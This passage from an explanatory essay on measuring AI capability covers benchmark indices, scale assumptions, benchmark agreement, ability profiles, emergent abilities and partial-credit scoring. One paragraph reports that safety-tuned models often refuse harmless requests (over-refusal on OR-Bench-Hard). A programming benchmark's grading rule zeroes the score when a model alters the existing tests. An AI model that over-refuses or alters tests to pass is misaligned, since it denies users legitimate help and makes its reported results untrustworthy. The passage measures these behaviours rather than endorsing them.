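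The direction of average growth was therefore mostly stable, but its size varied. However, the eight Colorado scales all used logistic curves, so their agreement can't show whether a different kind of curve would have changed the direction. Testing that requires methods with different assumptions, such as Thurstone's, which dates from 1925 and assumes that ability follows a bell curve within each grade. *A comparison of developmental scales based on Thurstone methods* (1998) applied three versions of it, and two versions of item response theory, to North Carolina mathematics tests. Every method showed that pupils improved from grade 3 to grade 8, but only one of the three Thurstone versions gave results similar to those of item response theory.

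Better methods have reduced at least one disagreement, over whether the differences between pupils shrink or grow from grade to grade. They appeared to shrink on early scales based on item response theory, but generally appeared to grow when measured with older methods. Briggs and Weeks report that the early software may have caused some of the shrinkage, and that studies using a newer way of estimating the scales found no consistent shrinkage.

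Epoch AI has much less data than the school researchers. A good school test may draw on hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of pupils, while Lewis says the ECI draws on about 50 benchmarks and 200 models.

### How much of the trend survives

The sizes of ECI gaps still have some value, because people can often tell that one gap is bigger than another without knowing either exactly. In Lewis's example, Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is clearly much larger than the first. Similarly, the 24 ECI points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 almost certainly represent a bigger improvement than the single point between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, since only a very strange curve would reverse that order.

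But such comparisons work only when the gaps differ greatly. They can't show whether a 10-point gain at one end of the scale equals a 10-point gain at the other, or whether progress sped up by a factor of 1.5 or 2.5.

A reader of Lewis's essay asked what evidence could prove the criticism wrong, and suggested some tests. Epoch AI could recalculate the ECI with several common link functions and see whether the 2024 speed-up remains. It could score each model only on benchmarks older than the model, which nobody could have designed with that model in mind. Or it could let a benchmark's slope differ between models released before it and those released after.

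Lewis expects the speed-up to survive a change of link function and to weaken only slightly if the index used older benchmarks. Lewis thinks this would not confirm that the steps are equal, since every version of the calculation could share the same error. If the speed-up disappeared, that would be strong evidence against it. However, using older benchmarks would leave out so many scores that even a real trend might be hard to detect.

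Lewis is right that survival would not be proof, but it would be some evidence. Lewis also proposed a simulation that could support either side. It would give each benchmark a slightly different curve and measure the false speed-up or slowdown that results. If small differences in shape produce large errors, nobody should read speeds from the ECI. If large errors require curves far stranger than any in the real data, the assumption of a shared shape is good enough for most purposes. Without such a simulation, Lewis has shown that the ECI's steps might be unequal, but not that they are far from equal.

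### The example of temperature

Temperature scales once had a similar problem. Early thermometers had floors and ceilings, since mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures that people wanted to measure. Neither liquid expands perfectly evenly, so mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different readings, and no one had a correct thermometer to check them against. Lewis cites *Inventing Temperature*, by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, on how scientists solved this problem. They used imperfect thermometers to develop better theories of heat, then used those theories to build better thermometers, until they had a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular liquid.

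AI research has some advantages over both early thermometry and psychology. Researchers can reset a model and retest it as often as they like without tiring it, and they can remove parts of it to see what changes. They have also found fairly regular laws that relate a model's errors in predicting text to the computing power used to train it.

Lewis is nevertheless doubtful. The thermometers' readings differed only slightly, because most liquids expand nearly evenly, whereas measures of AI differ in the basic shape of progress they show. The ECI rises roughly in a straight line, while time horizons grow exponentially. Thermometer makers also had the freezing and boiling points of water as fixed references, but AI researchers have very few references that don't depend on the tests themselves.

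Training compute might provide a way to check whether the steps are equal. Ho and colleagues compared capability with training compute in three families of Meta's Llama models. On their original scale, where GPT-5 is about one unit above GPT-4, ten times as much compute added about 0.41 units in the first Llama family, 0.46 in Llama 2 and 0.28 in Llama 3.1. If ten times the compute always produced the same real improvement, the lower figure for Llama 3.1, the newest family, would suggest that a unit represents a larger improvement near the top of the scale than near the bottom. But some training methods may also benefit more than others from extra compute, and with only four models in each family, the estimates are too rough to show which explanation is right.

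## Whether one number can describe AI capability

The ECI predicts all of a model's scores from one number. If those predictions were perfect, every benchmark would rank the models in the same order, even if the steps on the scale were unequal. We can therefore test whether one number is enough by checking how well benchmarks agree on the order.

### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models. Every pair of benchmarks had at least five models in common. The median Spearman's rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Two benchmarks with that correlation typically rank about one in four pairs of models in opposite orders.

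The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. (Another paragraph on the same page swaps these two figures, probably by mistake.) Scores on benchmarks in different categories therefore typically agree almost as well as scores on benchmarks in the same category.

These correlations probably overstate how well benchmarks agree about competing models, because some of the models were released years apart. METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Fiction.liveBench, which tests how well models follow long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other tests.

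In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) estimated how much release dates contribute to the correlation between benchmarks, using 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.82, and it was still 0.71 after Krakauer subtracted the score that a straight-line trend predicted for each model's release date. So, at least in this small group, models that were good for their time on one benchmark tended to be good for their time on the others.

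### Claudiness

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for patterns that a single number misses. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

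Burnham analyzed the scores behind the ECI, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first principal component, which Burnham calls general capability, accounted for about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it resembles an ordinary average. Burnham filled in missing scores using similar cases in the data, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

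The second component was only about as large as one that random data might produce, but it had a recognisable pattern. Its weights were positive on tests of office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative on tests of video understanding, simple physical prediction and FrontierMath Tier 4. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

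When the first component has only positive weights, the second always has both positive and negative ones. The negative weight on FrontierMath therefore means only that Claude models scored lower on it than their general capability would suggest, not that they were bad at mathematics.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a similar pattern using the method behind the ECI. On SWE-bench Verified, the software test, the method predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. The evidence also isn't independent of Burnham's finding, because both studies used Epoch AI's collection of scores.

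Such differences can disappear quickly. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored at least as high as GPT-5.5 Pro on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test on which earlier Claude models had been relatively weak.

### Why studies find different numbers of abilities

Psychologists use a related method, factor analysis, to look for a few underlying abilities that could explain why some test scores rise and fall together. Several researchers have applied factor analysis or principal component analysis to language models' test scores, with very different results.

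*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten popular benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic puzzles. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used eight tests of safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

| Study | Data | Share of variation in the largest factor | Factors kept |
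|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | 1 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | 1 |
| Kearns | 19 tasks from one benchmark | 72% of what the tasks share | 5 |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 models, 8 safety benchmarks | 47% | 3 |

According to Krakauer, the largest factor in human tests usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. By this measure, most of these collections look more one-dimensional than human intelligence, but the result depends heavily on which tests and models are used and how the calculation is done.

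In the safety study, models that did well on HarmBench also did well on SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89. But models that did well on either tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A cautious model does well on the first two and badly on the third, so no single number can rank models correctly on all three. These tests measure a model's behaviour more than its capability, which may be why they conflict much more sharply than mathematics and coding tests do.

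The number of abilities researchers find can depend on how they assume abilities relate to scores. One factor dominated when Kearns assumed a straight-line relationship, but with a logistic curve the two largest factors were almost equal, accounting for 41% and 37% of the shared variation. The assumed curve can also affect how large the steps on a scale appear.

The choice of models matters because factor analysis finds only abilities on which the models differ. If every model in a study can spell, or none can, the study won't find a spelling factor. The ADeLe Team, which has developed an alternative to these methods, uses this and the narrow sets of tests to explain why Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) while Ilić found only one in the same year. So the number of factors in a study isn't a count of the abilities models have.

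The structure may also change over time. Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived. The drop could reflect developers starting to specialise, but the later figure comes from only four models.

Krakauer offers another sign of specialisation. After Krakauer removed the general factor from the five benchmarks, some pairs remained positively correlated, such as hard mathematics with hard science questions (0.59) and simple arithmetic problems with coding (0.53). Seven of the 10 correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24, but this is less informative. The general factor gave all five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so what remained of each model's scores had to add up to about zero, which alone forces the average correlation to be about −0.25.

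### One deep ability or many separate ones

Burnham describes two possible reasons why one component explains so much. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must work on each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

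AI's history offers examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, while early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though it would also fit a deep world if that training improves models at other tasks.

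The effect of model size is similarly ambiguous. In Kearns's data, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of each model's number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). Kearns concludes that a dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. But making a model larger may improve it at nearly everything by increasing a deep ability.

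The train-before-test study provides some evidence that a single ability underlies benchmark scores. Benchmarks agreed much more closely on how models ranked once every model had the same preparation, so much of the original disagreement came from differences in what the models had been trained on. The study did not show whether the agreement came from one ability or from several that are all stronger in larger or better-trained models.

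Burnham suggests testing models on unusual tasks that developers have not prepared them for, and checking whether the results follow general capability. They should in a deep world but might not in a contingent one. However, outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract attention partly because the best models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of tests.

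*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* comes close to such a test. It gave ten models three kinds of task that psychologists use on people: completing abstract patterns, searching boxes while remembering which ones they had checked, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' average results correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 popular benchmarks, as the deep reading predicts. But when the pattern task was presented as multiple-choice questions with images, its results had almost no correlation with that benchmark average (0.09). They did correlate with results on ARC-AGI-2's visual puzzles (0.87), though only six models had taken both. These are too few models to settle the question. The tasks are also well known in psychology, so the models' training data may have included a great deal about them.

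A more direct test would be to train a model further on one skill and measure how much it improves at unrelated ones. If the unrelated skills improved substantially across many such experiments, the deep reading would be much more plausible. The contingent reading would be much more plausible if each skill improved only with its own training.

The answer affects what the ECI can predict. In a deep world, a high score should mean that a model will also do well at work that no benchmark covers. In a contingent world, it would mean only that the model does well at the kinds of task its developer worked on. Burnham expects capabilities to keep improving broadly even in a contingent world, but only while developers can afford to work on each one.

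### Putting people on the scale

A single scale works even less well when it includes people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* as if they were models, to give the numbers a more familiar meaning.

The lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks because they are easy for people but have been hard for AI. On the other 30, the human groups ranked in the expected order. Average people scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54 and experts in the relevant field 2.54, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the lab included all 38, average people scored higher than the experts.

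This happened because the groups had taken different tests, and the scale measures a test's difficulty by how badly AI models do on it. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which models found hard, so their high scores raised their rating a lot. Three volunteers got every question right on one of these tests, VPCT, which involves predicting which bucket a ball will fall into. The skilled generalists had mostly taken difficult science tests such as GPQA Diamond, where they scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing.

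Missing data explain part of the problem. When the lab added estimated scores for tests that some groups had not taken, most of the expert groups ranked above average people again. But even with better data, one scale can't show both that people beat models on VPCT and that models beat most people on GPQA Diamond.

Later in 2026, the lab's researchers replaced the single capability with four skills. For a test with a guessing floor g, a natural form of their equation is

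expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Each θ is one of the test-taker's skills, each a is how much that skill counts on the test, and d is the test's difficulty. The researchers named the skills after the tests that depend on them most: abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence"), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. With more than one skill in the model, two test-takers can rank in opposite orders on tests that rely on different skills.

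The four-skill version predicted scores that had been left out much better than a single scale did. By August 2026, it placed leading models above every group of people in scientific knowledge and about level with skilled generalists on agentic tasks. On abstract puzzles, the models were probably better than the average person but worse than experts.

However, estimating four skills requires far more data than estimating one, and only 6% of the possible scores were available. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of skills. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that new models in a series usually improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten final runs placed the groups of people differently, and in those runs the best models were still worse than average people at abstract puzzles.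 The comparison on older question-answering tests means little, because no leading model had taken the tests that define that skill most clearly.

### Profiles of abilities

Another approach is to choose the abilities in advance and rate how much of each a question requires. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) does this with ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which has 18 scales, including logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, knowledge of natural sciences, how unusual the question is and how long it takes to answer.

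Each scale runs from 0, where the question doesn't require the ability, to 5 or more. A written guide describes each level and gives three examples. In one classic puzzle, Sally looks for a marble where she left it, not knowing that Anne has moved it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 examples and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. GPT-4o's ratings scored 0.86 on average against theirs, on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement.

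To measure one of a model's abilities, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions that don't demand more of any other ability. They plot how often the model succeeds at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike an ECI value, this score doesn't change when new models appear.

The profiles can explain results that seem contradictory. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K but only 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, although both are meant to test mathematical reasoning. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires levels of only 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities, while hard OlymMATH questions require about 4 or 5. The model scored 59.1% on GPQA, slightly below its 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH. GPQA requires less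 reasoning than easy OlymMATH but also a good deal of scientific knowledge.

The ratings also show how poorly many benchmarks match their descriptions. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each of the 20 benchmarks covered a wide range of difficulty in the abilities it claimed to test and required little of other abilities. None did both. For example, a civil service exam that claimed to test logical reasoning depended more clearly on knowledge of applied and social sciences. This is a problem of construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Two benchmarks may therefore agree because they make similar hidden demands.

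Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 models to predict whether that model would answer a particular question correctly, using the question's ADeLe ratings and how easy its answer was to guess. They tested the programs on kinds of task left out of the training. Given one question that the model had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions achieved 79%. On entirely new benchmarks, the figure for the programs using ADeLe ratings fell to 75%, but the alternatives fell further.

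These results show that the ratings contain useful information about how hard a question is for a model, but are weaker evidence that models have 18 distinct abilities. The programs learned from thousands of each model's past answers and didn't use the ability profiles. An earlier version of the paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), reported that six of the dimensions predicted about as well as the full set, but the 2026 version reports that no subset came close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power. The main comparison also doesn't include a program that uses a single rating of overall difficulty. Including one would show more directly how much the separate scales add.

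The levels are only roughly comparable. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 should be able to answer a level 3 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. But most five-year-olds can solve the puzzle about Sally's marble, which the researchers suggest might rate 4. They leave proper calibration to future work. The tests also need harder questions, since few rate 5 or more. Today's leading models are much stronger than OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study, which answered 84% of all the questions correctly.

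Even an accurate set of profiles would not always show which of two models is better. In the study, larger models generally knew more, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic and mathematics, even when fairly small. A company choosing between a large model and a small reasoning model would still have to decide how much its work depends on knowledge and how much on reasoning.

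## All-or-nothing tasks and graded tasks

Every method of combining benchmarks starts from scores on single items, so someone must first decide how to score a partly right answer. All-or-nothing tasks are scored pass or fail, while graded tasks are scored on how well the model did or how far it got.

The nature of a task sometimes determines whether it is all-or-nothing or graded. A proof with one gap does not prove its theorem, but a translation can be better or worse without ever being simply right. Some graded tasks have no maximum score. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the example of AlgoTune, which measures how much AI systems can speed up numerical programs.

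In other cases the scoring rule makes the difference. The judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad give partial marks for incomplete proofs, and in 2025, as Epoch AI notes, they marked AI systems' solutions by the same criteria as those of human contestants. A tester can also make a graded task all-or-nothing by setting a pass mark. If Z is the quality of a model's answer and τ is the pass mark, then, in the notation of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026),

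pass rate = P(Z > τ)

A translation can improve a great deal below the pass mark and still fail, then pass after one more small improvement.

*FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that look up financial information, scores the same answers in three ways. Its 123 questions have a total of 701 pass/fail criteria. The first score is the share of all criteria that the agent meets. The second gives each question 100 points, divided among its criteria using weights that experts chose. The third counts a question as correct only if the answer meets every criterion. Finding raw facts earns about 60% of the weighted points, so an agent that found every fact but checked no sources and did no calculations could earn that share and still complete few questions, or none.

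Vietnam's school-leaving examination uses a rule between these extremes. Some of its questions consist of four true-or-false statements. A candidate who judges three correctly gets half a point, and one who judges all four correctly gets the full point. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied the official rules to eight AI models. On the 2025 history exam, Qwen3.5-27B ranked at the 77th percentile of human candidates under the official rule. It would have ranked at the 90th if each statement had been worth a quarter of a point.

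### A job with 50 steps

Suppose a job has 50 steps and fails if any one of them fails. If a model completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, then

average share of steps completed = p

chance of completing the whole job = p⁵⁰

The table compares the two measures and adds a shorter and a longer job.

| Share of steps completed | Success on a 10-step job | Success on a 50-step job | Success on a 500-step job |
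|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | about 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | about 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

As the model's success rate per step improves from 90% to 95% to 99%, its graded score appears to rise steadily, by 5 points and then by 4, but its success rate on the 50-step job rises by 7 points and then by 53, which looks like a breakthrough. Both measures put the three versions in the same order. But the second improvement is slightly smaller than the first in graded score and about seven times as large in success rate on the whole job.

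The average number of failed steps, which falls from 5 to 2.5 to 0.5, explains the difference. Each failed step lowers the graded score by the same amount, but the job succeeds only if no step fails, which seldom happens when the average is well above 1.

The jump comes at a different point for each length of job. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% makes the 50-step job feasible, but the 500-step job stays almost impossible until the rate gets close to 99.9%. Steady improvement can therefore look like a series of breakthroughs on longer and longer jobs. Lewis suggests that long software tasks work roughly like this, with small differences in success per action becoming large differences in success on whole tasks.

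Real steps are not independent, however. Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% of the Vietnamese true-or-false statements correctly. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all four statements right on about 74% of the questions (0.926⁴). It did so on 81%, because its errors tended to fall on the same questions. An agent may also notice a mistake and fix it before it ruins the job. Both effects make long jobs easier than the formula suggests.

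### The debate over emergent abilities

In the early 2020s, language models sometimes seemed to gain abilities suddenly as developers made them larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from smaller models. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then scored far higher. Google's LaMDA models made the same kind of jump at 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and Google's PaLM beat chance only at 540 billion parameters.

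Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring partly explained the jumps. The arithmetic tests gave no credit for nearly correct answers, so small improvements could accumulate without raising the score. On six tests, they found that small models got better at predicting the right answer even while their scores stayed near chance. But they called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer exactly right.

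Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric had created many of the jumps. If a model gets each digit of an L-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with a probability of about p^L, as in the 50-step job. The average number of wrong digits is about L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

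They tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact matching, the scores jumped. When they scored the same answers by how many corrections each needed, the improvement was smooth. They then generated many more test problems, which showed that even the small models were right more often than chance. The original tests had been too short to detect such low success rates.

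Multiple-choice questions have a threshold even though they have no sequence of steps. Suppose a model's most probable wrong option stays at 35% while the right option rises from 20% to 30% to 40%. Scoring only the model's top choice gives 0, 0 and 1. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the truth, and the jumps disappeared.

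They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, where over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under exact matching or the top-choice rule. They even created a jump in an image-recognition network's scores by counting a success only when the network classified several images in a row correctly.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps were impossible, and later studies have found some that remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On eight of twelve test sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which included MMLU and GSM8K, models of three sizes stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

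Du and colleagues found the same threshold on MMLU when they measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer, which has no pass mark. The evidence from the Brier score was less clear because the score began to improve before the threshold, although they argue that such an improvement doesn't always mean a model is better at the task. Scores also climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends more than it jumps.

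Chance can produce sharper jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers. They used hundreds of random seeds, which change a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. At many sizes, the networks split into those that could add numbers longer than any they had seen in training and those that could not. As the networks got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trained one network of each size would probably have seen a jump.

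The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of error. They found a similar split in a language model with 500 million parameters after resetting its last layer and retraining it with 80 seeds. Some versions scored close to 0% on MMLU because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored 25% or more. Nobody can afford to train the largest models dozens of times, so it is hard to know how much of a sudden gain in one of them is due to luck.

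Other evidence comes from following a single model through its training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes a study that tracked predictions of a million tokens over five training runs. The error on individual tokens sometimes rose or fell suddenly, at consistent points in different runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that appeared together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. These results make it unlikely that scoring rules explain every jump. But they concern changes during training, often in small models, and do not show how many of the abilities on the original lists would still appear suddenly under a better metric.

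Researchers have made more progress with forecasting. When all scores are near zero, there is no trend to extrapolate, so *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gave models part of a worked solution. Varying the amount turned each benchmark into a series of easier versions. Without hints, the models in one family scored close to zero on GSM8K until their training compute reached about 10²² operations. When shown half the words of a solution, models trained with less than a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%.

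In another version, a stronger model that could see the solution helped choose each word. Using results from models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the unaided score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual 25.9%, while the usual method was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks in their main comparison, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Many gains that seem unpredictable can therefore be predicted with a finer measure. However, the method needs either a worked solution or a stronger model, so it can't forecast when AI will solve a problem that nobody has solved.

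### What an average of passes and failures hides

Most benchmarks consist of pass/fail items but report a percentage, which is a graded score. The percentage can rise smoothly even if the model learns each item suddenly, because it learns different items at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, make a similar argument about training loss. The average over all examples falls smoothly, but when they grouped examples whose errors changed together, they found sudden improvements on particular skills.

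The average also doesn't show how reliable a model is on each task. A score of 50% could mean that the model always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, or that it passes every task half the time. A user who knows which tasks the model passes can depend on it for half of them in the first case, but for none in the second.

Giving credit for parts of an item can change which model ranks higher. Suppose a test has four-part questions. Model A gets three parts right on every question, while model B gets all four right on 60% of the questions and none right on the rest. A has the higher share of correct parts, 75% to 60%, but B completes 60% of the questions and A completes none. The Vietnamese rule also puts B ahead, with 0.6 points per question to A's 0.5. The differences are smaller for strong models but remain. Nguyen and colleagues calculated that a model with Claude Sonnet 5's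 share of correct statements could earn from 0.869 to 0.932 points per question, depending on how its errors were distributed across questions.

### Repeated attempts

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers can repeat a pass/fail task and use the success rate as a graded measure.

The measure is coarse when there are few attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to flipping a coin, where F flips can show the chance of heads only to the nearest 1/F. Five attempts can give only 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, and a result of 0% is weak evidence that a model can't do the task, because a model that succeeds 45% of the time would still fail all five attempts about 5% of the time. In the 50-step job, a model that has a 90% chance of completing each step has a 60% chance of failing all of 100 attempts.

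One solution is to run the model on a task repeatedly until it succeeds. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that does this to estimate very small success rates on individual tasks. Researchers can then use small models' success rates to predict how often larger models will solve each task.

Testers can summarise repeated attempts in two quite different ways. If a model succeeds with probability q and its attempts are independent, then over k attempts

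chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

chance of succeeding every time = qᵏ

With q at 50% and five attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%, and the chance that all five succeed is 3%. The first figure suits work where someone can easily recognise a good answer, such as a proof that a computer can check. The second suits work where the user has to trust each answer.

The two figures also distinguish the two models that scored 50% on average. The model that has a 50% chance of passing each item would pass 97% of the items at least once in five attempts and 3% every time. The model that always passes half the items and never passes the others would score 50% on both measures. Most real models fall in between, since some items are easy for them and they tend to repeat the same mistakes on others.

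### Partial credit in a current benchmark

ExpertCrowd-SWE, a programming benchmark from the freelancing company Toptal, uses a grading system that combines partial credit with strict requirements (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026). It has 100 tasks, each a request for a change to a large software project. The typical request is 148 words long, but the engineer's solution changes 471 lines of code.

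Each task has a list of criteria, typically about ten, with weights that add up to 1. Most criteria are automatic checks of how the software behaves. The model gets a score between 0 and 1 on each criterion, and the basic score is the weighted sum of these scores.

The engineer who wrote the task can mark some criteria as "blockers". If the model fails one, its score can't exceed a fixed cap, such as 0.60. Some tasks also have "gates", such as a rule against altering the project's existing tests, and failing any gate reduces the score to 0. With a cap of 0.60, a change that earns 0.85 on the criteria but fails a blocker gets 0.60, or 0 if it also alters the existing tests.

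Vrdoljak and colleagues tested seven models, with five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, too close to say which was better. The advantage of partial credit was clearest among the four weakest models. Each earned full credit on only about 5 to 19 of its 500 runs (1.0% to 3.8%). With partial credit they scored 32% to 40%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three.

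The models look less reliable under strict scoring. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit on all five runs. The team chose tasks that were hard for current models, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail at ordinary programming.

A score of 40% depends on the weights the engineers chose, and it does not mean that the model did 40% of the work or that a project's maintainers would accept 40% of its changes. An all-or-nothing rule needs no weights because it gives no credit for partial success.

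### When unfinished work has value

Graded scores can show progress long before a model finishes a task. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit PowerPoint slides, rejected an earlier rule that gave an attempt 0 if it failed any critical requirement. In one case, an agent had added a missing circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place, and the new rule gives it some credit. This helps a developer see whether the agent is improving, but the diagram is still wrong for anyone who needs to use the slide.

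MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI and METR developed, shows how strict pass/fail scoring can hide partial progress. A model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and the new version must behave exactly like the original. According to Epoch AI, the best models in early experiments made substantial progress on the hardest tasks but did not complete them. Pass/fail scoring would give these attempts the same score as a blank file. The unfinished work has real value if a programmer can complete it, but a company that needed an exact replacement could not use it as it is.

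The value of a given success rate also depends on the use. Lewis contrasts an autopilot with scientific discovery. An autopilot that gives the right control inputs 90% of the time is about as useless as one that is right 50% of the time, and the last fraction of a percent matters most. Improving from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score but removes 90% of the errors.

In scientific discovery, even rare success can be valuable if people can recognise it. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and a computer can check each proof. If the attempts are independent, 200 of them give about a 63% chance of at least one correct proof. However, that many attempts may be expensive, and a model that lacks a key idea may fail every time. Low scores on such tasks can still represent important results. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 3% on FrontierMath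 Erdős by solving two open problems.

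## Human working time and money as common units

In a percentage score, a pass on a five-minute task counts as much as a pass on a five-hour one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, avoids this by working out how long each task takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in expert working time, that it should complete half the time. This measure allows very different models to be compared on one chart. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that GPT-2 could barely write a coherent paragraph, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write complex programs, so almost any ordinary test would be far too hard for GPT-2 or far too easy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

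### How METR measures a time horizon

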